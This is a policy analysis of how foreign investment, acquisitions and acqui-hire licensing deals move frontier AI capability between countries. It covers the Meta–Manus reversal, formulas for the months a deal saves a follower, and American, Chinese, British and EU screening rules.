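Britain has no special right to the Gemini weights, and Google decides who may use them. But Britain kept a large group of people who know how to train frontier models, and they take some of that knowledge to other employers when they leave. The knowledge also reaches other countries. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office before he co-founded Mistral in 2023.

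Google can slow these departures with noncompete clauses, which reportedly last up to a year for some of its British staff. A year is longer than the seven-month lag, so a leaver's knowledge of particular models would be out of date by the time a rival could use it, but their skill in running large projects would still be useful.

Whether Britain lost a frontier company through the sale depends on what DeepMind would have done without Google. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year Google waived a £1.1 billion debt that DeepMind owed it. Few British investors would have covered losses like these in 2014. But OpenAI and Anthropic later raised far more while remaining independent, and DeepMind might have done the same if it had survived on its own into the 2020s. The case is a reason to estimate separately where an acquired company's researchers will work and who will control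 what they make.

### Manus: a purchase and its reversal

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched its agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek.

The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in spring 2025. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that by May the Treasury was asking whether Benchmark should have reported the deal under new US rules on outbound investment. Benchmark's lawyers thought it did not have to, partly because Manus trained no models of its own. Manus built its product on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and fine-tuned only some of them. The lawyers also argued that the company was not really Chinese, since its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands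 and it had staff in four countries.

The first argument is stronger than the second. A company that relies on other people's models has little expertise in training models for an investor's money to improve, and $75 million buys little frontier research. Still, agents can advance through better methods for using a model, and Manus' chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had already published open models meant to reproduce OpenAI's o1. The investment probably saved the company little time, because Tencent and other Chinese investors were also backing it.

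In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. The company also moved its intellectual property, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). Most of the technology that Beijing later tried to protect had therefore left China months before an American company bought Manus.

Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion, when Manus' revenue was running at about $100 million a year. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal in January. In March the authorities called Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, while their staff kept working in Meta's Singapore office, according to Quartz (2026).

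On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a one-line statement prohibiting Meta's purchase of Manus and telling the parties to reverse it. It was the first time China had used its foreign investment security review to undo a completed deal, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). China had also considered using its technology export controls, but those would not have let it reverse a change of ownership.

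Trivium China doubted that Beijing had an obvious way to enforce the order on a Singapore company with an American owner. Meta complied anyway. It had reasons to do so apart from investment law, since it had earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024 and Manus' founders were still within Beijing's reach.

The separation took four months:

- **Early June:** Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus, as Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported.
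- **August 11:** Manus announced that it would become independent again.
- **August 23–24:** It deleted the data that some users had created since the purchase, after letting them make backups.
- **September 1:** It formally resumed independent operations under its founders.

In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

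#### What could have moved in five months

Meta and Manus worked together from December 29 until about June 1, including five weeks after Beijing's order. Meta described the teams as "deeply integrated," according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Nobody has published a list of what they shared, but Manus' business limits what they could have shared.

| Part of capability | What could have moved | After the reversal |
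|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Other companies' models, fine-tuned by Manus | Meta can delete its copies, but outsiders cannot easily check |
| Training know-how | Methods for making agents plan, use tools and combine several models | Meta's engineers keep what they learned |
| Skilled people | Manus staff in Meta's Singapore office | The founders went back to running Manus; how many staff left with them is not public |
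| Compute | Use of Meta's data centers, if Meta allowed it | Ended |
| Access to a running model | Meta employees' use of the Manus agent | Ended in June |
| Money | More than $2 billion for the sellers | Original investors planned to buy the company back for about $2 billion |

Five months was long enough for Meta to master Manus' methods. The earlier estimate for a lab that already trains large models was two to four months with good documentation, and Meta also had the engineers who wrote the code. But these methods would have done little to help it train a larger model. OpenAI and others were selling competing agents, so Meta could have built something similar without Manus. The purchase probably saved Meta no time on its frontier models and at most a few months on its agent products.

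In June, Meta gave instructions to move Manus projects onto its own systems, possibly because it already had a good substitute, in which case Manus was worth little to it technically, or because it had built one using what it learned from Manus. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Some knowledge could also have moved from Meta to Manus. Manus staff had access to Meta's internal data systems until June. They may have seen what Meta planned to build, and a competent company can act on such plans within weeks. Manus has since taken money from Chinese lead investors, and in June it was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). China's order may therefore have brought a team with five months' experience inside an American AI company closer to China. There is no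 evidence that anyone took Meta's secrets, and a company that does not train large models could not have done much with Meta's training methods. But an estimate that counted only what Meta learned would miss any knowledge that Manus gained.

Manus was no weaker when it left Meta. By June its revenue was running at about $500 million a year, five times the level when Meta bought it. This growth resembles that of the Spanish firms that expanded by selling through a foreign parent, though Manus was already growing very fast before the purchase.

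#### What the order could not take back

Chinese law lets the authorities end a deal, force the sale of shares or assets, and restore the parties to their earlier position (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The parties can return shares and delete files. But no order can make Meta's engineers forget how Manus built its agent, as Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out, and Meta had not said how it would prove that it had removed the technology from its products.

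A regulator could demand such proof, for instance by having an independent expert compare the two companies' code. That would catch copied files but probably not a method that Meta's engineers had rewritten from memory. The regulator could also require Meta to keep engineers who had worked with Manus off similar projects for a year, but this would be a heavy burden on Meta, and Beijing would have no reliable way to check compliance.

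The order did not reverse the move to Singapore either, at least at first. It stopped an American company from owning Manus, but the people and servers did not return to China. In August, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) still listed the United States and Singapore as the places where it stored its data.

The reversal took effect after five months of joint work, so it could recover less than an order in the first week would have, before the teams had shared much. Keeping the two companies' staff and systems apart until the review ended would have protected more of Manus' technology, but China would have had to require this before the sale or soon after it.

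### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A company can get a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up. It pays for a license, usually nonexclusive, and hires the founders and many of the researchers. The start-up survives with fewer staff, and its investors receive much of the license fee. Such deals usually close faster than a merger and are less likely to face a competition review before closing.

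In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to Inflection AI, a Californian chatbot developer, and hired most of its roughly 70 employees, including Suleyman, who had left Google two years earlier. Google made similar deals with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, for about $2.7 billion, and with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, for $2.4 billion. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI for a minority stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from the AI chip designer Groq for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder.

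A deal like this can transfer know-how better than an ordinary acquisition. The buyer chooses the people it wants, they agree to come, and the license covers the code and weights they will need. The main drawback for the buyer is that the start-up can usually license the same technology to others.

All of these deals were between American companies. Microsoft's deal with Inflection came closest to crossing a border. In April 2024, a few weeks after the deal, Microsoft opened an AI lab in London under Jordan Hoffmann, who had worked at DeepMind and Inflection. Some of the Californian start-up's expertise thus reached Britain through an American company, without a foreign buyer. The British competition regulator examined the deal and concluded in September 2024 that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, though it cleared this one.

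A foreign company could still copy the method, for example by opening an office in San Francisco, hiring 30 researchers from a struggling American lab and licensing the lab's latest model. The deal would not appear on a list of foreign shareholdings because no shares would change hands. But it would transfer weights, know-how and people from the six-part list, and it should save the buyer about as much time as buying the whole lab.

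Reversing this deal would be even harder than reversing the Manus purchase. A government could cancel the license, but there would be no company to return, and the 30 people would already have new jobs. In the Manus case, Beijing stopped two of Manus's people from leaving the country, and its June 2026 rules now cover sending technical experts abroad. The lab could not rely on its employment contracts to keep its researchers either, because California does not enforce most noncompete clauses.

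## Estimating the months a deal transfers, with worked examples

When a foreign company hires 30 researchers from an American lab and licenses its latest model, a reviewer has to judge how much the company gains. Two formulas give a rough answer. One covers technology that helps once, such as a set of model weights, and the other covers know-how that speeds up everything the recipient does afterwards. The results below are only illustrations, because every input is a judgment, guided by past evidence where there is any, and nobody has tested the formulas against real AI deals.

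### Gains that come once

one-off gain in months = p × s × max(0, L − D)

- **p** is the chance that the item, such as a file of weights or a training method, reaches the recipient.
- **s** is the share of the gap to the frontier that the item closes once the recipient can use it.
- **L** is the recipient's lag in months when the deal takes effect.
- **D** is the delay in months before the recipient can use the item.

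The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero when the delay is longer than the lag.

Suppose a foreign company with enough chips licenses the weights of the best American model on its release day. The contract guarantees delivery, so p is 1. The weights give the company all of the model's capabilities, so s is 1. Copying the file, testing it and connecting it to the company's systems takes two weeks, so D is 0.5 months. With a lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023, the license saves 1 × 1 × (7 − 0.5) = 6.5 months.

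Now suppose a technology company buys a small strategic stake in the lab and sends engineers to a technical meeting every quarter. The lab may keep its best methods out of those meetings, so p is 0.5. A few methods without the data, code and experience close only part of the gap, so s is 0.2. The investor also has to train a model before it can benefit from the methods, so D is 3 months, the time Epoch AI assumes for a new training run. The stake saves 0.5 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.4 months, or 12 days.

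A passive investor who receives only annual accounts might still have a 5 percent chance of learning something equally useful, perhaps from a talkative executive. If it needs six months to make sense of what it heard, the gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × (7 − 6) = 0.01 months, or about seven hours, which is effectively zero.

The patent evidence suggested about one month for an investor with some view into a lab, with a range of zero to two and a half months. The formula gives one month only if s is 0.5, meaning the meetings convey half of what separates the two companies. That seems too much for four meetings a year, so 0.4 is the better guess. Still, the difference between the two estimates is a fair indication of how uncertain both are.

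These results are averages. The strategic investor's 12 days, for example, come from a 50 percent chance of saving 24 days and a 50 percent chance of saving none. Averages are more misleading when an event is rare and large. If a deal creates a 2 percent chance that the full weights leak, the average gain is 0.02 × 6.5 = 0.13 months, which looks harmless. A reviewer should record it as a 2 percent chance of a 6.5-month gain.

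An analyst runs the formula once for each item on the contract list but cannot simply add the results, because the gains can overlap. For example, a company that already holds the frontier weights does not reach today's frontier any sooner by also learning how the lab trained them. The one-off gains can never total more than L.

#### What the months mean in practice

The frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so 6.5 months equals 7.6 points, close to the gap of about 8 that Epoch AI reports between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strategic stake equals half a point. Epoch's confidence interval for a single model, GPT-5.2, runs from 148.8 to 157.2, so the index could not confirm afterwards that the stake had made a difference.

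Test results from CAISI (2026), a US government center, can also be used to convert months into the share of tasks a model solves. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, so a month corresponds to roughly 58 points. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. A follower's model that solves half the tasks in some set would therefore solve 53 percent of them after gaining 0.4 months, and 89 percent after gaining 6.5.

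### What happens when the lag changes

The lag is the best-measured input, yet since 2023 it has ranged from four months to 14 for Chinese models.

| Deal | p | s | D | Gain if L = 4 | Gain if L = 7 | Gain if L = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to the weights | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Strategic stake with technical exchange | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Passive stake | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

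The strategic investor's gain grows elevenfold from the shortest lag to the longest, though the lag grows only three and a half times. This is because the three months of training take up most of a short lag but little of a long one. The deals rank in the same order at every lag, and the license always yields at least 12 times the gain of the strategic stake. A reviewer can therefore decide which of several deals deserves the most attention without knowing the exact lag.

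The lag matters more when a reviewer has set a threshold, and estimates of it depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, estimated a lag of eight months. With L at 8, a license to frontier weights would save DeepSeek seven and a half months and a strategic stake would save half a month. With L at 2, the license would save one and a half months and the stake nothing. CAISI's figure is the safer one, since developers naturally report the tests on which their models do well.

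The gap also differs by skill. V4 solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A reviewer worried about hacking should use the lag in hacking ability, even if a general index is easier to find.

For the strategic stake, p and s are as uncertain as L, because nobody has measured either for an AI deal. Suppose p could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, s from 0.1 to 0.4, D from two months to four, and L from four months to ten. The lowest values for p, s and L with the longest delay, D, give zero. The highest values with the shortest delay give 0.75 × 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 2.4 months. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so most plausible results are well below two months.

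It is often easier to work backwards from the saving a government would object to. If that is one month or more, then with a lag of seven months and a delay of three, the deal reaches the threshold when p × s is at least 0.25. The reviewer can then ask the lab's engineers whether the planned meetings could plausibly convey a quarter of what separates the two companies, which they can answer more confidently than they could estimate the months saved.

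### Gains that continue

Know-how can also make the recipient faster at everything it does later:

continuing gain in months per year = 12 × r

Here r is the rise in the recipient's pace of progress. If r is 0.10, the recipient makes 13.2 months of progress in a year instead of 12.

Two figures from past research can stand in for r. Bai and colleagues attributed 8.3 percent of the improvement in Chinese partners' cars to their joint ventures. As a rate of progress, that is one month in every twelve. (Strictly, the venture turns 11 months of progress into 12, a rise of 9 percent, but the difference is under three days a year.) Akcigit and colleagues found 17 percent more patent applications in the technologies where a country's companies had invested. If patents measured progress, that would be two extra months a year.

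In the discussion of minority stakes, the same 17 percent amounted to one month because that calculation assumed the investor copies faster but always follows the leader, so the gain stops growing. Here the gain accumulates, and at two months a year an investor seven months behind would catch up in about three and a half years. A small shareholding is unlikely to achieve that, which is one reason to treat two months as a ceiling.

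#### Why both figures are probably too high for AI

The car makers' slow start lasted well beyond five years. Bai and colleagues estimate the extra resemblance between a venture's cars and its partner's own at 0.001 between the venture's fifth and tenth years, and at 0.131 for ventures older than ten years. An AI partnership that followed the same timetable and ended after five years would have an r of zero.

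The car partners also started with almost everything to learn, whereas an AI lab seven months behind has less to copy. In Akcigit and colleagues' model of startup investment, learning from an investment is worth less as the technology gap closes. It is also worth less if technology already spreads well without investment, as it does in AI through published weights and papers.

Patents are also a flawed measure of pace because a company can file more of them without becoming more capable. The estimated effects for Chinese investors were two to three times the average, which would make r between 0.34 and 0.51 and the gain four to six months a year. At that rate, a follower would close a seven-month lag in 14 to 21 months by buying minority stakes. It is more plausible that the rise in patents overstates the rise in capability.

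An earlier version of the car study offers a rough test of the lower figure. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the ventures raised the quality of the partners' cars by 3.8 to 12.7 percent between 2007 and 2014, compared with what would have happened if foreign companies had been free to invest without a partner. This is a rise in the level of quality, not in the pace of improvement, so it does not strictly belong in the formula. If we use it there anyway, we get between half a month and one and a half months a year. One month is in the middle of that range, which is mildly reassuring.

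For a well-run AI joint venture, a central value of a few weeks a year seems sensible for r, starting only after the partners have worked together for some time. For a minority stake without technical exchange, r should be zero.

#### What could make them too low

The 8.3 percent leaves out what the whole industry learned from foreign companies, so an analyst estimating the full effect of letting a foreign lab into a country has to add it. AI labs also have more reason than the state-owned car makers did to immediately use what they learn.

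The larger risk is that AI itself becomes part of the know-how. Frontier companies already use their models to do research. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the resulting advantage perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A company that obtains a frontier model's weights also gets the research assistant that the frontier lab uses. Suppose this assistant speeds up the company's research by 20 percent. The license would then save 6.5 months at once, plus as much as 2.4 months for each year the assistant stayed better than the one the company would otherwise have had. A better engine does not help design the next one, so neither the car study nor the patent study could have picked up an effect like this.

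### Why weights help once and know-how can last

Weights do not improve after delivery, so the advantage they give shrinks over time. A company that trails the frontier by seven months and receives today's best model starts with a seven-month advantage. One month later, its own research would have reached the level of the frontier six months before delivery, so the advantage is six months. After seven months the advantage is gone, because the company's own research or the next free download has caught up with the licensed model.

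Rights to successor models keep the holder's advantage constant while the contract runs. If a license keeps the holder half a month behind the frontier instead of seven months behind, the advantage is six and a half months in the first year and still six and a half months, not 13, in the second. When the license ends, the holder falls back to its old lag over the following seven months.

Training know-how starts with almost nothing and accumulates. The table follows three recipients who would all otherwise trail by seven months.

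| What the recipient gets | Advantage after 1 month | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one model | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| Weights of every new model, by a license that is still running | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Know-how that adds 8.3 percent to its pace | 0.1 months | 1 month | 3 months |

The last row uses the upper bound and leaves out the time needed to master the know-how, so it overstates the recipient's gain. It still changes the comparison. A government that fears an attack in the next few months should worry most about weights, while one concerned about a rival's capabilities in three years should worry more about a lasting working relationship between engineers than about the one-time delivery of a model.

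Only lasting know-how, such as skill in managing large training runs, belongs in the second formula. A tuning trick is a one-off item with a small s. If an analyst expects engineers to learn from adapting a licensed model, that learning is a separate item with its own p and s.

### Where estimates go wrong

An estimate should not rise with the price if the investor's rights stay the same, so the one-off formula has no term for money, even though a large payment makes a transfer look large. Akcigit and colleagues repeat a case from a Pentagon report about Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company whose three-dimensional mapping software has military uses such as planning missions. In 2013 Skyline took money from a Beijing company, and its president attended a developer conference in Beijing. The Chinese partner later displayed Skyline's technology on its website under a heading about the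 military and national defense. The business relationship explains that better than the number of shares, and a reseller contract with no investment might have had the same result. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI came with no reported technical rights.

An estimate may also credit the deal with progress the recipient would have made anyway. This has happened if the estimated saving is longer than the wait for a substitute. If the recipient could download an equally good model in four months, a license to today's weights saves it three and a half months, even if its own research would have taken seven. Much can also be learned without investing. The Pentagon report describes how a research institute tied to the Chinese military used public announcements to find American start-ups with defense grants.

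The baseline is harder to set when some sources of China's capability might be cut off. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, and researchers who return home. If Washington closed some of those routes, the lag would lengthen and any remaining route would become more valuable. Ahmed reports a possible lag of nine months, in which case the license would save eight and a half. An estimate should therefore state which routes its author assumes will stay open.

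Mistakes about compute can make an estimate too high or too low. Some estimates credit a recipient with months it lacks the chips to use, and never mention how many chips it has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warned against comparing countries by their best models alone, because the United States has far more and better chips. Its forecast that China would probably match American models in 2025 did not come true, but the warning still applies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. At that ratio, two countries with identical weights could run very different numbers of copies. For a recipient with few chips, s should be well below 1 even if the contract transfers the whole model.

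Other estimates put the transfer at zero when a deal conveys chips but no know-how. Parrack suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root relationship. If that relationship holds for smaller changes, a deal that gives a lab 17 percent more compute would raise its pace by 8 percent, as much as the car ventures did. Doubling the lab's compute would raise its pace by 41 percent, or five months a year. These figures extrapolate far from a single pair of rough numbers, but even half that five-month gain would exceed anything a quarterly meeting could convey. This is also the only case in which the size of the payment matters, provided the recipient can buy chips with the money.

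The last error is to trust contract terms that nobody audits. An analyst makes this error by setting p close to zero because the contract forbids a transfer, when no one can name who checks compliance. In the car industry, an analyst who looked only at recorded patent transfers and licenses would have estimated almost no transfer, although the partners were learning in other ways. Even honest compliance may not be enough, because frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, according to Parrack, who cites RAND's research on securing weights.

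The estimated gain of 0.01 months for the passive stake assumes that the investor receives only financial accounts, as the contract specifies. If the lab's staff brief the investor's engineers every quarter anyway, p becomes 0.5, D becomes 3 and the gain rises to 0.4 months, forty times as much. Where nobody checks that a restriction is followed, the analyst should use the p that would apply without it.

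## What investment screening catches and what it misses

Once an analyst knows which part of a deal accounts for most of the estimated months, the last step is to find a law that covers that part. Investment laws mostly sort deals by who is buying and which shares or rights the buyer gets, while the estimated months depend on weights, know-how, people, compute and access. These laws are therefore well suited to screening a board seat at a frontier lab, but poorly suited to screening a license to its weights.

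### Foreign investors in American companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can attach conditions to a foreign purchase of an American business or ask the president to block it. Before 2018 it could act only if the foreign buyer gained control, so an investor who bought 10 percent and sat on the board could often avoid review.

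Congress changed this with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. Since February 2020, CFIUS can also review small stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets any of the information, board or decision rights described earlier.

The size of the stake doesn't matter for this test, which fits the estimates well. In the earlier example of a strategic stake, the gain of 0.4 months came entirely from quarterly technical meetings and would be the same with 1 percent of the shares or 20. An investor who gives up the meetings and has no other special rights avoids the review but also loses most of the gain. The law therefore also reduces the transfer of capabilities in deals that never reach the committee, because start-ups and investors leave the sensitive rights out of their contracts.

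A board seat triggers review on its own partly because the technical-information test is narrow. For critical technology, the test covers know-how needed to develop or make the technology, but not financial results. News that a rival's new research direction is working might not qualify, although a competent lab could act on it within weeks. A director or observer would hear that news at ordinary board meetings.

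The test is weak for AI because "critical technology" mostly means technology on American export control lists, which were not written with language models in mind. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Whether CFIUS can review a small stake in a frontier lab may therefore depend on what the lists contain on the day of the deal, or on how much sensitive personal data the lab holds. CFIUS can review a purchase of control regardless of the lists or the data.

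Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory in some cases, including when a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of an investor that buys at least 25 percent of a sensitive business. The Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic are almost certainly below 25 percent. CFIUS can still look for unreported deals, and Traders Union's *U.S. Treasury outlines CFIUS process changes to support investment screening* describes plans to examine them more closely.

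The same plans include faster processing for investors from allied countries. In February 2026 the U.S. Treasury asked for public comment on a fast track (*Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). A full review can take 90 days, which is a long time for a company raising money for chips. A fast track makes sense for questions about the investor, such as who owns it, because the answers rarely change between deals. It makes less sense for reviewing the contract, because a trusted fund that gets technical briefings learns as much from them as any other investor would.

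#### How Chinese venture investors responded

Chinese investors reacted to the reform before it took full effect. Reuters reported in January 2019 that they had put a record of about $3 billion into American start-ups in 2018, hurrying to close deals before the law passed in August, and that new deals then slowed sharply.

The timing suggests that the law deterred them, but Beijing had also restricted money leaving China since late 2016, and the trade war began in 2018. Investment totals don't show which rights investors gave up. If Chinese funds had kept investing but stopped asking for board seats, the reform would have achieved its purpose without changing the dollar figures. The patent study discussed earlier can't show the law's effect because its investment data end in 2015.

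### American investors in Chinese companies

The Treasury said the American program on outbound investment focuses on investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The program covers share purchases, some loans, joint ventures, newly built operations and some stakes in foreign funds. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not review deals one by one. Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules ban a deal, require them to notify the Treasury, or do neither.

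The AI rules in force since January 2025 classify Chinese companies by what their systems are for and how much compute was used to train them.

| Tier | Training compute, in operations | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | More than 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance |
| Notifiable | More than 10²³ | Cybersecurity, digital forensics or control of robots |

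A model close to the frontier has already fallen below the compute threshold for an investment ban. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half the threshold. Judged by that model alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in its developer, Moonshot, in early 2026 and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

The threshold also becomes less effective over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, a lab in December 2026 needs about a seventh of 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained at the threshold when the program began.

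The Treasury has issued one penalty so far under its outbound investment program. Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, failed to report that a Chinese fund it controls had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) dates the investment to April 2025. The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). The fine was more than twice the investment, which would have paid for about three minutes of Anthropic's compute at its May 2026 rate of spending. The case shows that the program reaches deals made through subsidiaries, but not that it has stopped an important transfer.

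#### The COINS Act

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act of December 2025 wrote the program into law for seven years. Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. The Treasury may add others after consulting Congress and the public.

The act also authorizes sanctions on some Chinese companies and directs the government to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that it also adds a process, modeled on the one CFIUS uses, for finding deals that investors failed to report. This could matter more than a longer list of technologies, because investors classify their own deals and the program depends on someone checking them.

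#### The October 2026 proposal

On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act. They would ban American investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose, so investors could no longer go ahead with such deals by notifying the Treasury. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), following an executive order that President Trump issued on September 29. The name doesn't affect how capable a system must be to fall under the ban. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

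The proposal would also change which companies count as Chinese. The current rules look mainly at where a company is based and whether Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The new test would add companies where a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct management through votes, a contract or some other means. A company's principal place of business would also include the place where it does most of its work, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus, in which the Treasury struggled to justify questioning Benchmark's investment.

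Wiseman and Tang report that the proposal exempts many financial investments, including stock purchases, and applies only to investments above $50,000. According to Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026), however, the $50,000 exception only removes the duty to notify, for deals that total no more than $50,000 over 12 months, and banned deals stay banned at any size. If Radar Digital is right, the exception would not help anyone investing in Chinese AI, because every covered AI deal would be banned.

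The ban could still change before it takes effect. The Treasury is accepting comments until December 7, 2026, and the act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The current rules remain in force until the new ones take effect, and the new ones would not apply to earlier deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### Arguments about a flat ban

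Supporters of a flat ban can point to Kimi K2.5. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because the technology moves too fast for a single threshold to identify the advanced models. Lowering the thresholds would help only for a while. An investor can't easily check a start-up's training compute before investing, and a start-up that wants the money has a reason to understate it. Intended use is no easier to check, since the same model can sort parcels or surveillance footage. Under a flat ban, no one would have to assess either compute or intended use.

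The ban would also cover help that is hard to detect, such as an investor's advice, contacts and news about American labs. This help does not depend on how large a model the recipient has trained. A young company that has trained nothing yet might gain the most from it, and a compute threshold would miss that company.

The main argument against the ban is that it is too broad. Suppose an American fund buys 2 percent of a Chinese maker of warehouse robots that run on a downloaded model. The fund has no training methods to pass on and the robot maker trains no frontier model, so the estimated saving is zero months. The Treasury would ban this deal on the same terms as an investment in DeepSeek.

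A ban would also deprive the government of information. Venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors have filed the 100 or so notifications so far, which cover chips as well as AI. Officials learn something from each one about which Chinese companies are growing and who is backing them. The proposal would largely eliminate lawful AI deals that require a notification, and investors who break the rules will not report themselves.

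American business groups have warned that companies from other countries could take any market share Americans give up in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rhodium Group expects this concern to lead the American government to press its trading partners for matching rules. Compliance will also cost more. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that investors will need "more substantial compliance programs."

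Under the new test of who controls a company, the ban could apply to an AI company that a Chinese engineer founds in Singapore after leaving Beijing, even if no money, staff or code remains in China. The company could be covered because a Chinese citizen directs its management. The founder may then turn to Chinese investors. If the aim is to slow China's labs, it may be worth encouraging American investment that draws skilled people out of China.

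Dropping the thresholds is easier to justify than banning everything below them. A narrower rule could ban investment in companies that train large models from scratch and require notification for the rest. This would stop the deals most likely to matter and still provide information about the others. But someone would have to define "large" and keep the definition up to date, and the Treasury is proposing a flat ban because it no longer thinks a fixed number can serve as that definition.

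### China's controls

The Chinese government also restricts deals. Its investment review undid the Manus sale, its export controls cover TikTok's algorithm, and in April 2026 it reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get its approval before accepting any American capital.

Such instructions are not published rules, and outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply them. As long as they hold, an American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot needs both governments to agree. For the best-known Chinese labs, the American ban would stop few deals that Beijing would have allowed. The ban would matter more if Beijing started allowing these deals, which it could do without announcing it.

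China has also tightened its rules on what its own companies and citizens take abroad. After the June 2026 controls on experts, training and staffing, an outbound investment regulation took effect in July and further measures on December 1. The American program has no equivalent of the staffing rules, although people carry most of the unwritten know-how.

A government can enforce such rules only while the people are within its reach, and Manus' staff in Singapore no longer were. Even full control of experts would not stop the largest transfer out of China, the publication of model weights. Anyone in America can download Kimi K3, for example, without investing in Moonshot.

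### Britain and the European Union

Since January 2022, Britain's National Security and Investment Act has required buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, to get approval before their stake passes 25, 50 or 75 percent. A deal without that approval is void. As first defined, the AI category covered only AI for identifying or tracking objects, people and events, for advanced robotics and for cybersecurity. The government can also call in smaller stakes for review if they bring influence over a company's policy, usually for up to five years after the deal.

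British law, unlike most investment rules, covers purchases of assets as well as companies, and assets include ideas, information and techniques. In July 2022 the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, even though the deal involved no shares. The same power could cover a license to an AI lab's weights or training code, but only if officials hear about it, because buyers of assets don't have to notify the government.

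In the European Union, the country where the target company is based decides whether to allow a foreign investment, though a 2019 regulation lets the European Commission and other member states comment. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sectors that includes AI. Rules on small stakes vary by country. France usually reviews a non-European investment in a sensitive unlisted company once the investor holds more than 25 percent of the votes, so a fund that took 10 percent of Mistral with an observer seat would probably not need approval. The equivalent American rules can cover a stake of any size if it comes with a board or observer seat.

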